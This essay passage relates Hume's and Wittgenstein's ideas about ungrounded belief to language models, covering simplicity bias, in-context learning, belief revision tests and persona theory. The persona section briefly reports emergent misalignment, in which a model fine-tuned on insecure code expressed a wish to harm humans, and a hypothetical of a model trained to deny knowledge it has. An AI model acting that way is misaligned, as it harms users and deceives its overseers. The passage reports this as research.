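Suppose someone has tried six of the eight kinds and disliked them all. The two untried kinds are both hot and bright, one with a smell and one without. Each could be tasty or bad, so 2 × 2 = 4 of the 256 rules fit this person's experience. One rule is that no bowl is tasty, and another is that only hot, bright bowls are tasty. The other two are that only hot, bright bowls with a smell are tasty, and that only hot, bright bowls without a smell are tasty.

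Each untried bowl is tasty under two of these rules and bad under the other two. Someone who guesses "bad" for both bowls will be right twice if the first rule is true, never if the second is, and once if either of the others is. On average, half of these guesses are right, and the same is true of any other pair of guesses. So no method of predicting from the six labels can beat a coin toss on average across the four rules. This would still be true if the six bowls had not all been bad, because any six labels would leave four rules split in the same way.

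*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general version. If there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen m of the inputs with their labels, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the data. Fixing the label of one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the fitting rules, or one in k, assign that label. In the oatmeal example, that is two rules out of four. More data reduce the number of fitting rules, but those that remain still split evenly among the k labels on every unseen input.

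This is the simplest of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. David Wolpert, who proved influential versions of them in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this goes too far, because an average that counts every rule equally assumes a world in which nothing can be learned. They defend a weaker claim, that any method of predicting from data alone will do badly in some situation where another method would do well. The Humean needs only this weaker claim. It also shows that giving every rule equal weight is itself an assumption, since an eater who does so can learn nothing from breakfast.

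A learner has to give some rules more weight than others to do better than a coin toss. One popular scheme favours rules with short descriptions, halving a rule's weight for each extra bit. If the four rules take 3, 7, 8 and 8 bits in some language, their weights are 1/8, 1/128, 1/256 and 1/256, a ratio of 32 : 2 : 1 : 1.

| Rule that fits the six bowls | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, smelly | Length | Share of the weight |
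|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | bad | bad | 3 bits | 32/36 |
| All hot, bright bowls are tasty, and no others | tasty | tasty | 7 bits | 2/36 |
| Only the hot, bright, smelly bowl is tasty | bad | tasty | 8 bits | 1/36 |
| Only the hot, bright bowl with no smell is tasty | tasty | bad | 8 bits | 1/36 |

The simplest rule gets 32/36 of the weight, or about 89%. When the shares are added up, the probability that each untried bowl is bad rises from 50% to 33/36, or about 92%. The eater has tasted nothing new, so the whole change comes from the description lengths, which the eater did not learn from the oatmeal.

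### Learning the bias from experience

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to learning from earlier problems which rules to favour. Someone who has eaten many kinds of porridge, for example, may know that bad batches are usually bad throughout. But if each past problem counts as a single observation, labelled with the whole rule that turned out to be right, then past problems leave the next one just as open as six bowls left the seventh.

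They also apply this to evolution, which people often mention as the source of our own biases. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to answer every number from 0 to 18 with a number in that range. One number comes up each day, and only the creatures that answer with the same number survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors get those three right. But if every possible wiring was equally common at the start, only one survivor in nineteen will get a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Real evolution can do better because chemistry produces simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones, so it started with a bias that selection didn't create.

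Hume's circle concerned the justification of induction, and people expect the billiard ball to move even without a justification. The counting result is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to do without ungrounded commitments, because it concerns the ability to predict. A learner with no bias wouldn't expect anything in particular. A language model that predicts new text better than chance must therefore have a bias that it didn't get from the text, and everything it learns in pretraining depends on that bias.

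### What networks compute before and after training

The counting argument shows that a successful learner has some bias, but not which one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias of small neural networks. The inputs were the 128 possible strings of seven bits, which allow 2¹²⁸ possible yes-or-no rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They gave a ten-layer network random weights, recorded which rule it computed, and repeated this a hundred million times.

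The researchers got simple rules far more often than complicated ones, and the probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially as its description grew longer. They measured length with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by finding repeated patterns. If every rule had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have got the same one twice. The networks hadn't been trained, so the bias must have come from the architecture and the way the researchers drew the random weights. A rough explanation is that many different sets of weights make a network answer "always no", since they only have to keep its final score low, while a complicated rule requires many weights to balance one another.

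The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. To test whether the simplicity bias explained why the networks did better, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. This makes simple rules less dominant in networks with a particular activation function (the nonlinear function that produces each unit's output). The networks with the weaker bias still fitted the training examples perfectly, but they did significantly worse on new inputs when the target rule was simple. When the target rule was very complicated, both kinds of network did badly.

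Even under the weakened bias, the simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of description, so the complicated rules were together more likely than the simple ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, had already described this kind of bias. According to Mingard and colleagues, earlier work typically couldn't change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success. The comparison between the stronger and weaker bias makes that much less likely.

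The training method can also favor simplicity. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps helping to reduce the loss. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, links small weights to short programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat proves that the smallest total size of weights that can compute the function approaches K / log₂ K, in suitable units, as K grows.

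The logarithm comes from how much information a network can store. When weights have a fixed, limited precision, each one holds only a few bits, and most of the information lies in which weights are non-zero. In a large network with N non-zero weights, specifying the position of each one takes roughly log₂ N bits, so together they can store about N log₂ N bits. If the formula were accurate for a program of a million bits, a network would need about 50,000 non-zero weights to represent it. With the right amount of weight decay, the best possible result of training is therefore about as compressed as the shortest program that accounts for the data.

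Gradient descent may not find that best result, and Musat's preliminary work suggests that typical weights don't follow the same pattern. The theorem concerns looped transformers, which run the same block of calculations repeatedly with a growing memory. Most language models aren't built that way, though writing out intermediate steps gives an ordinary transformer a similar power. The evidence about large language models is indirect, since it comes from small networks learning yes-or-no rules and from a theorem about ideal solutions. It does show that a design can produce a preference for simple rules even if nobody intended it to.

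### Simple in which language?

The oatmeal calculation measured description lengths in an unspecified language. In another language, the rule that hot, bright bowls are tasty might take 3 bits, and the rule that no bowl is tasty might take 7. The same arithmetic would then give each untried bowl a 92% chance of being tasty, even after six bad bowls in a row. An eater who used this language could correctly say that they preferred the simplest rule.

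In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed to get around this by considering every possible program and giving shorter ones more weight. One general-purpose computer can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length, so description lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant. This has encouraged the idea of a universal preference for simplicity that all good learners would approximate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, is sceptical, partly because the constant can be arbitrarily large. For any given data, a suitable choice of machine can produce almost any description lengths.

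No computer could run the universal predictor either. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that every predictor a computer can run fails on some learnable sequence. For any program that predicts zeros and ones by giving probabilities, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next digit a digit to which the program gave a probability of at most 50%. This sequence follows a definite procedure, so some other program could predict every digit of it, but the first program never learns to. The proof also applies to every practical approximation of Solomonoff's predictor.

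Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues, who had pointed out a similarity between their networks and Solomonoff's method. Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting and possibly significant, but doubts that calling it an approximation of a universal bias helps. Any set of probabilities is a preference for simplicity in some language, so finding that a network's bias matches a particular compression method "can only be a starting point". The next step is to ask which kinds of data suit that bias.

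In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace the bias in typical networks largely to a popular activation function, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They searched automatically for activation functions that would generalise better on particular datasets. For image classification, the search found almost nothing better than the ReLU. On sixteen tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can completely change the answer, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method. The new activation functions closed that gap by letting the networks learn more complicated rules. A preference for simplicity therefore helps networks classify images but often makes them less accurate on tabular data.

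In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that the word "simplicity", as used in newer explanations of deep learning, makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of good method. Classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a small enough class of rules will probably do about as well on new data as on its training data, even if every rule in the class is complicated. According to the newer explanations, networks favor individual rules that are simple, but the three philosophers know of no comparable theorem linking the simplicity of a single rule to its accuracy.

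This objection is serious if the aim is to explain why neural networks succeed. It is much weaker against the claim that their bias plays the role of animal faith, because that claim doesn't require the bias to be justified. Hume thought no one could justify custom, and if the critics are right, no one can justify a network's preference for simple rules either.

Ebtekar and colleagues still defend a form of universal induction. They accept that no language is absolutely simplest, and propose measuring how briefly someone could specify a program using everything already available to them. Specifying the text of *Hamlet* takes thousands of words from scratch, but only a few for someone who knows where to find a copy. They prove that any predictor that substantially outperforms their ideal learner must contain information about the data that the ideal learner couldn't access. This seems the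 best answer to the complaint about languages, though their ideal learner is also impossible to run. It still leaves an ungrounded element, because the learner's predictions now depend on the information it happens to start with.

### Guarantees that depend on a list

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a more modest reply to Hume. Many standard learning methods need both data and a model class, the collection of rules the user thinks worth considering. The simplest such method picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If the examples are independent draws from a single source, the chosen rule's error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most √(ln N / (2n)) on average, where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, that is about two percentage points.

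The opposite method is to pick the rule that makes the most mistakes. The same mathematics shows that this leads towards the worst rule in the class, which gives some reason to prefer a sensible method to a perverse one, provided they start from the same class of rules. The paper combines this with a criticism of Hume taken from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that every inference needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A cook and an astronomer can each rely on assumptions about their own subject. Wittgenstein's geologist does much the same when she takes the age of the earth for granted.

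Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim to have refuted Hume. Someone still has to justify the choice of model class, and doing so from experience would require further assumptions. The guarantee also assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, which is a large part of what Hume wanted a reason for. They add that deep learning doesn't fit their account neatly, because it is hard to separate the method from the model class. A transformer can represent an enormous number of rules, and its design and training make some much easier to reach than others. The assumption that a statistician would state at the outset is instead implicit in many design choices, and the engineers may not know what it is.

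### Two sibling detectors

*Wittgenstein and ML*, a post on the forum LessWrong, connects architecture with hinges by comparing two programs that judge whether two children are siblings. Each program takes two photographs as lists of n numbers. It multiplies each number in the first list by each number in the second and by a weight for that pair of positions, then adds up the results and a constant. The higher the total, the more likely the program rates the children to be siblings.

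The first program learns a separate weight for every pair of positions. If n = 100, it has 100 × 100 weights and a constant, or 10,001 parameters. One weight is for position 3 in the first photograph and position 40 in the second, and another is for position 40 in the first and position 3 in the second. Being a sibling works both ways, so with enough training these two weights should become almost equal, say 0.81 and 0.79. Swapping the photographs will then hardly change the answer.

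The second program learns only one weight for positions 3 and 40, and uses it whichever photograph comes first. It has 4,950 weights for pairs of different positions, 100 for positions paired with themselves, and a constant, which makes 5,051 parameters. It gives the same answer when the photographs are swapped, even before training.

The post judges what a program believes only by its answers, and by that standard both programs believe that if Ann is Ben's sibling, then Ben is Ann's. But the post counts this belief as a hinge only in the second program, where the architecture guarantees it. In the first program it is a "free belief", stored in weights that could have turned out differently. The post sorts human beliefs the same way. The belief that Cairo is the capital of Egypt is free, while the beliefs that the external world exists and that one is on Earth are hinges.

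Retraining the two programs shows the difference. Suppose their developer now wants to know whether the first child is the *older* sibling of the second, and trains both programs on pairs of siblings shown in both orders. The first program can learn weights that make the order matter. Training cannot change the second program's symmetry, so it still gives the same answer for Ann and Ben as for Ben and Ann. Exactly one of those answers is right, so it will score 50% however long the training goes on.

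One reader of the post doubted that a brain or a modern language model stores "101 is a prime number" and "I am currently on Earth" differently, since both seem to be learned. Someone replied that being on Earth is also in the brain's architecture, and another reader wondered how the structure of a brain could encode that. The first reader suggested that for language models it might be better to look at what a model produces from an empty prompt, which would depend on learned expectations.

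This objection seems right, and it fits Wittgenstein's child, who learns about the mountain from a story. Surrounding beliefs hold such a certainty in place, but none support the second detector's symmetry. The symmetry would stay just as fixed even if every photograph in the world counted against it, whereas enough progress in rocketry could dislodge Wittgenstein's certainty that no one has been to the moon. If the symmetry resembles anything in *On Certainty*, it is the hard rock of the riverbank, and most of his examples aren't like that.

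Another reader argued that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn to overcome a built-in hinge, as physicists did when they accepted quantum mechanics against their intuitions. The second detector can't do this, because no setting of its 5,051 numbers makes the order matter. But if engineers put it inside a larger network that also received the photographs separately, the other components could learn to correct its output, so that the symmetry no longer determined the answer even though it was still in the architecture.

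Large language models are more like that larger network. The bias that Mingard and colleagues measured makes complicated rules less likely without ruling them out, and enough data can overcome it. Transformers do have some stricter constraints, such as applying the same weights at every position in a text. What a transformer has learned about a phrase is therefore available on page forty as well as on page one, although it also receives information about position and can still learn to treat the two pages differently. This sharing of weights is perhaps the closest thing in the architecture to Hume's supposition that the future will resemble the past, but it contains no beliefs about siblings, planets or anything else.

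### How much the bias explains

The built-in bias meets two of the requirements for animal faith better than anything a model learns. It is ungrounded, because the counting argument shows that data can't supply a first bias, and no other reason supported it when the network began to learn. All of the model's later reasoning also depends on it, because the model couldn't have learned to reason without some bias.

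Further training also doesn't change the architecture, such as how the layers connect or which activation function they use. A developer can replace those, as Teney and colleagues did, but that means building and training a different network. The rest of the original bias may not last. The measurements on untrained networks depend on random starting weights, while fine-tuning starts from weights that pretraining has already shaped. The next developer can also change the weight decay and the size of the training steps. Only the architecture's contribution is certain to last, and nobody has measured how strongly it favours simple rules in a large model that starts from trained weights.

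The bias also stays stable in conversation, but this is unremarkable because a user who argues that simple explanations are overrated doesn't change the model's architecture, just as lecturing on Hume doesn't change how the lecturer's nervous system works. The user sees the model continue to answer questions and make plans, but these depend heavily on what it has learned.

The main weakness of the view is that the built-in bias has almost no content, whereas even Santayana's short animal creed had some. The bias therefore leaves open nearly everything that a model will assert or do. Suppose engineers trained one transformer on modern astronomy and an identical one on books that all described the sun as going round the earth. Both would have the same architecture and the same preference for simple rules. But if asked why it gets dark at night, the first would answer that the earth turns, and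 the second that the sun has gone round to the far side.

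## The view that it is what pretraining taught the model to expect

The two transformers trained on different astronomy books learned different things, so they give different explanations of why it gets dark. Perhaps, then, what a model learns in pretraining plays the role of animal faith. This view is closer to Wittgenstein than to Hume, because learned expectations have content that an architecture lacks, including expectations about falling cups, train timetables, and what people say at funerals.

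A model acquires these expectations much as Wittgenstein's child acquires the belief in the mountain. Few passages in the training text state that a dropped cup will fall, and even fewer give reasons for it. But in many, someone drops a cup and then sweeps up the pieces, so the model learns to expect the pieces without being given a reason to.

The model then interprets everything else through these expectations. Suppose someone types, "My flight lands at nine. Can I make a ten o'clock meeting in town?" A useful reply has to allow for passport queues, luggage and traffic, though the question mentions none of them. In post-training, a few thousand examples of good replies can teach a model to be helpful only because it already has expectations about the flights, eggs and tax forms that the replies discuss.

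Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains how the world can still shape a background absorbed from text. The idea of a fever developed over a long time, as people checked feelings of heat, thermometer readings, calibration standards and estimates of normal temperature against one another and corrected them. Medical writing records the results, so a model can inherit some of this correction without using a thermometer. But if doctors revise the normal temperature after training ends, a model that has only its weights to go on can't take the revision into account. Santayana's phrase "a secondary mind fed on books" describes this situation well, though most people's belief in Antarctica is also secondhand.

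### The prompt as evidence

Early large models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 surprised researchers by learning from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights. When a prompt contained "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ended with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability. Researchers call this in-context learning, and nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to do it.

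Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning is a by-product of predicting documents. A model predicts a document better if it can infer from the first few lines what kind of document it is. A short biography, for example, typically gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Pretraining therefore favours this kind of inference, and a prompt full of examples triggers it.

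They call the hidden kind of document a concept. In their account, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(next words | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(next words | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the last factor. Each concept starts with a prior, its share of the pretraining text, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the prompt.

Suppose 99% of the recipes in the training text come from modern cookbooks and 1% from eighteenth-century ones. The prior odds that a recipe comes from an old cookbook are then 1 to 99. A user types recipe lines in an antique style, and each line is three times as probable in an old cookbook as in a modern one. Each line multiplies the odds by three, so after n lines they are 3ⁿ to 99.

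| Lines in the prompt | Odds of old to modern | Probability of an old cookbook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 : 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 : 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 : 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 : 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 : 99 | 71% |
| 6 | 729 : 99 | 88% |

After four lines, the model should still lean slightly towards giving an oven temperature in degrees, but after five it should lean towards a brisk fire. Every line is equally strong evidence, but the first raises the probability that the recipe is old by two percentage points and the fifth raises it by 26. If only one recipe in 10,000 had been old, the probability would have taken nine lines to pass 50%.

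If the training text had contained no old cookbooks, the prior would be zero, and no number of lines could raise it. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that the concept behind the prompt is among those that generated the pretraining text. A prior of zero would act as a perfectly rigid hinge. But language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so it seems more natural to think of their commitments as differing in degree.

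A list of examples is unlike ordinary text, since no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still work in artificial text where each concept is a simple random process with hidden states. As the examples accumulate, the predictions become as good as possible, provided each example reveals more about the concept than the abrupt transitions between examples obscure.

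They also trained small models on artificial text of this kind. Transformers learned in context, and so did LSTMs, an older design that reads one token at a time. By altering the text, they found that this ability depended on the text's hidden concepts. This suggests that the ability comes from learned expectations more than from architecture, though both designs must have had some inductive bias to learn anything.

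### Departures from Bayes

If models reason this way, their predictions should pass certain tests. Suppose a learner treats every possible weighting of a coin as equally likely, then sees one toss land heads. Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. The learner now makes up a result for that toss. It makes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises its estimate to 3/4, or tails with probability 1/3, which lowers its estimate to 1/2. The average estimate is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as before. Made-up data contain no information, so on average they shouldn't change a prediction. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

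*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested whether several models' predictions drifted as they continued sequences of artificial data. Given 50 results from a weighted coin, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but models failed more often when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. A drug company that used such a model to fill in the missing half of a trial's results could get different answers depending on which patient it filled in first.

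Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that it isn't exactly Bayesian, but they measured how much the departures worsen its predictions. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random zeros and ones and compared their predictions of the next symbol with those of an exact Bayesian. The smaller model did worse than the Bayesian by 0.020 bits per symbol and the larger one by 0.011, where recording a fair coin toss takes one bit. These figures are for predictions blended with a 1% share of 50-50 guessing, which limits the penalty for an overconfident mistake.

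The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple running frequencies, especially after only a few examples. The models assigned some probability to symbols that hadn't appeared yet, as a learner with a prior would, whereas running frequencies assign them none.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, a more ordinary task. It answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers still in the text. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The model may have a stable opinion that takes a while to emerge, but it could also be continuing a pattern, such as six Cs in a row. The researchers acknowledge that settling doesn't prove the martingale property.

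Evidence written in ordinary sentences can cause much larger departures. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with various kinds of supporting material and had them state their confidence. Accurate material raised their confidence, as it should. But on science questions, irrelevant material, which should have made no difference, lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence from 85% to 71%. On arithmetic word problems, false working raised the model's confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

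The tests rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they are compatible with the looser idea that a prompt shifts weight among things the model has already learned. Hume's custom was never exact either. The failures do make it harder to say precisely what a model takes for granted. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a learner whose predictions never depend on the order of the data behaves as if it had a definite prior over hypotheses. When predictions do depend on an order that carries no information, there is no such prior. Researchers therefore can't expect to list a model's basic commitments as exact probabilities, since the commitments may change somewhat with the arrangement of the prompt.

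### The web of belief

Commitments that differ in degree fit the American philosopher W. V. Quine's (1908–2000) account of belief better than they fit Wittgenstein's hinges. Quine described our beliefs as a web that meets experience only at its edges. Beliefs about particular observations lie near the edge, while logic, mathematics and the general principles of science lie near the centre. When an observation conflicts with the web, some belief has to change, but the observation doesn't determine which. People usually protect the centre, because changing it would force changes almost everywhere else.

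*Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024) illustrates this with the planet Uranus, whose orbit didn't match the predictions of Newton's laws. Rather than give up the laws, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune.

Quine thought any belief could be revised, even a law of logic. Wittgenstein's geologist can't question the earth's great age and still do geology. Quine would say she protects this belief only because giving it up would force her to revise so many others, and that enough strange observations could justify doing so. The moon landing is easier to describe in Quine's way, because rocketry had already made the old belief easy to give up.

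If a model has a web of beliefs like Quine's, it should give up peripheral claims before central ones. Kim and Thorne tested this with 1,709 general facts, such as "young amphibians live in water". They paired each fact with an observation that seems to contradict it, such as a young amphibian living on land, and with an explanation that would reconcile the two.

In one task, the model chose whether the better explanation was that young amphibians don't live in water or that something like food or shelter had drawn this one onto land. In another, it chose whether to revise the general fact or a statement that no unusual predators or competition had driven the animals ashore. In a third, it drew its own conclusion from the fact and the observation. The table gives the percentage of cases in which some of the models kept the general fact.

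| Model | Explaining | Revising | Drawing a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 64 | 43 | 38 |
| Phi-2 | 91 | 62 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 23 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 16 | 33 |

GPT-4 protected the general fact about 80% of the time when explaining the observation, but only 16% of the time when asked what to revise. All five people who did the revision task protected the fact more often than GPT-4 did, three of them more than half the time. Kim and Thorne conclude that the models only partly behave as Quine's picture predicts.

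These tasks may not measure centrality very well. "Young amphibians do not live in water" is a poor explanation of one animal on land, so a model could reject it for that reason rather than to protect a central belief. In the other tasks, giving up the general fact is sometimes just good logic. Someone who is told that cardboard is never magnetic, and then that some cardboard is magnetic, should conclude that the first statement was wrong. Many of the facts also aren't very central, since a person who learned that some sharks live in lakes would have little else to reconsider. Kim and Thorne left out statements closer to logic than to science, which Quine put nearest the centre.

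They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, on false statements. The model learned direct denials of general facts about as well as denials of particular facts, and faster at first. Training on single counterexamples, such as one shark in a lake, had not overridden the general facts after five passes through the data. Results from such a small model are weak evidence about current models, or about elasticity, the tendency of a retrained model to drift back towards what pretraining taught it.

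The gap between GPT-4's two scores supports Moyal-Sharrock's warning that what a speaker says about a basic commitment is poor evidence of it. A better test of how central a belief is would be to change it and count how many of the model's other conclusions change. Researchers can try this by implanting facts.

The models also seemed to differ in how they drew conclusions. Phi-2 and the GPT models tended to treat the task as a logic exercise, while the Llama 2 models more often mentioned special conditions or measurement errors. Perhaps some were continuing the text as a logic student would and others as a working scientist would, since both kinds of people wrote some of the training data.

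### A cast of characters

Pretraining text has many authors and characters, and a model has to predict them all. In one story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. A model has to keep track of what each of them knows and hopes for to continue the story well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that an AI assistant's personality comes from this ability, which pretraining develops by teaching the model to simulate a huge range of characters. Post-training, in their view, then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical discussion of the idea, describes this as a shift of weight towards the Assistant that leaves the other characters available.

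On this account, each post-training example is evidence about what sort of character would write it. This would explain a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Malicious people are more likely than helpful ones to put security holes in someone's program, so the training made a malicious character more probable. Similar training did not have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code, since a helpful person might well write it on request.

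Other evidence comes from inside the models. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates assistant-like characters from others. The direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for character traits form early in pretraining, and adding one of these early directions to the finished assistant's internal activity still strengthens or weakens the trait.

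Stories can influence an assistant too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models trained on stories with contrasting characters later behaved like whichever character more closely resembled an assistant. But putting a good character into the training text may not be enough. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on a desired character from the first token scored 52.1% on the ConstitutionEval test at the end of pretraining. An ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training.

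Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks, with heads for a dice problem and tails for planning to poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such pairs of tasks, the version before post-training usually gave each outcome about half the time. The coin toss was in the user's message, so a model that merely simulated each character should not have favoured the Assistant's preferred task. Post-training had apparently changed more than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, but they also consider the possibility that the model itself has acquired preferences.

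*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a LessWrong post, calls the theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future. One commenter argued that if a model's best attempts at hard problems are better than anything people write, the parts of the model that predict human writers will have contributed little to them. Reinforcement learning on those problems strengthens whatever led to the best attempts, so it would shift weight to new parts. Another commenter replied that this training mainly builds skills, which can serve whatever goal the user sets, and also strengthens familiar traits such as diligence. Marks and colleagues hadn't noticed the theory becoming a weaker guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they think it could.

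If the theory is even partly right, pretraining gives a model many characters, each with its own picture of the world. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. In their example, developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice as a liar, or it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case no character is lying. The model would then take different things for granted about 2024 depending on which character it was playing.

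Almost all the characters a model can write probably share some expectations. A flat-earther and an astronomer disagree about the shape of the Earth, but both expect a cup they put down to be there a minute later. A model has to predict such things whoever is speaking, so it learns them from an enormous amount of text.

These shared expectations are the best candidates for animal faith that pretraining provides. They have more content than a preference for simple rules, and most of what a model writes about daily life relies on them. A model can suspend them to continue a cartoon in which a cup grows legs and walks off, but it may still assume that cups stay put when it plans a real kitchen.

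The expectations a model learns in pretraining don't determine how an assistant will respond when a user argues with it. The training text contains people who keep insisting that seven times eight is 56 and people who apologise and change their answer to 54, and pretraining teaches a model to predict both.

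## The view that it is the character given by post-training

The character that a model acquires in post-training may play the role of animal faith. A pretrained model can continue the conversation about seven times eight with a tutor who sticks to 56, or with one who apologises and switches to 54. Post-training makes one far more likely than the other. This character also determines what an assistant refuses to do, what it takes itself to be, and how far it trusts the user.

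Suppose a user spends an hour arguing that an assistant should explain how to make a nerve agent. He says that he is a chemist, that libraries hold the same information, and that refusing insults honest researchers. A well-trained assistant may admit that it can't answer every point and still decline. Its refusal didn't come from an argument, so losing one doesn't remove it. Similarly, a bookkeeper with a settled character may run out of replies to a clever friend who asks her to hide a loss, and still refuse.

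Learned expectations can't easily explain this steadiness, because a model that only continues documents will portray an honest bookkeeper or a crooked one, depending on the text it is given. Santayana's test of belief was an impulse to act. Post-training gives a model something closer to such an impulse, since an assistant tends to respond to a request in a particular way.

### What reward training does to a probability

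In RLHF, developers usually reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from the reference model, the version it started from. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives, and it is zero only when the two sets are identical. Beta (β) sets how strongly training penalizes the new model for moving away from the old probabilities.

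The best possible result takes only a few lines to derive. For each answer x, let p₀(x) be its old probability, p(x) its new one and r(x) its reward. Training tries to maximise

sum over x of p(x) × [r(x) − β log(p(x) / p₀(x))]

Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the two terms in the brackets combine, and the sum becomes

−β × sum over x of p(x) × log[p(x) / (p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The quantities p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities, p*(x). The sum then equals

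β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

Training can't change Z, and the divergence is smallest when p and p* are the same. The best new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

For example, suppose a pretrained model that doesn't know something bluffs with probability 0.9 and admits ignorance with probability 0.1. Raters prefer the admission, and its reward is higher by 1. With a beta of 0.25, the admission's weight is multiplied by exp(4), or about 54.6, and becomes 5.46, while the bluff's weight stays at 0.9. The new probability of the admission is 5.46/6.36, or about 0.86, though this result depends heavily on beta.

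| Beta | Factor by which the odds of B rise | New probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

Rarer answers need more reward. With a beta of 0.25, B needs an advantage of about 0.55 to become as likely as A, but an answer that started at one in a million would need about 3.5. An answer with an old probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Language models give every text at least a tiny probability, but training can't reward an answer so rare that the model never produces it.

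Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

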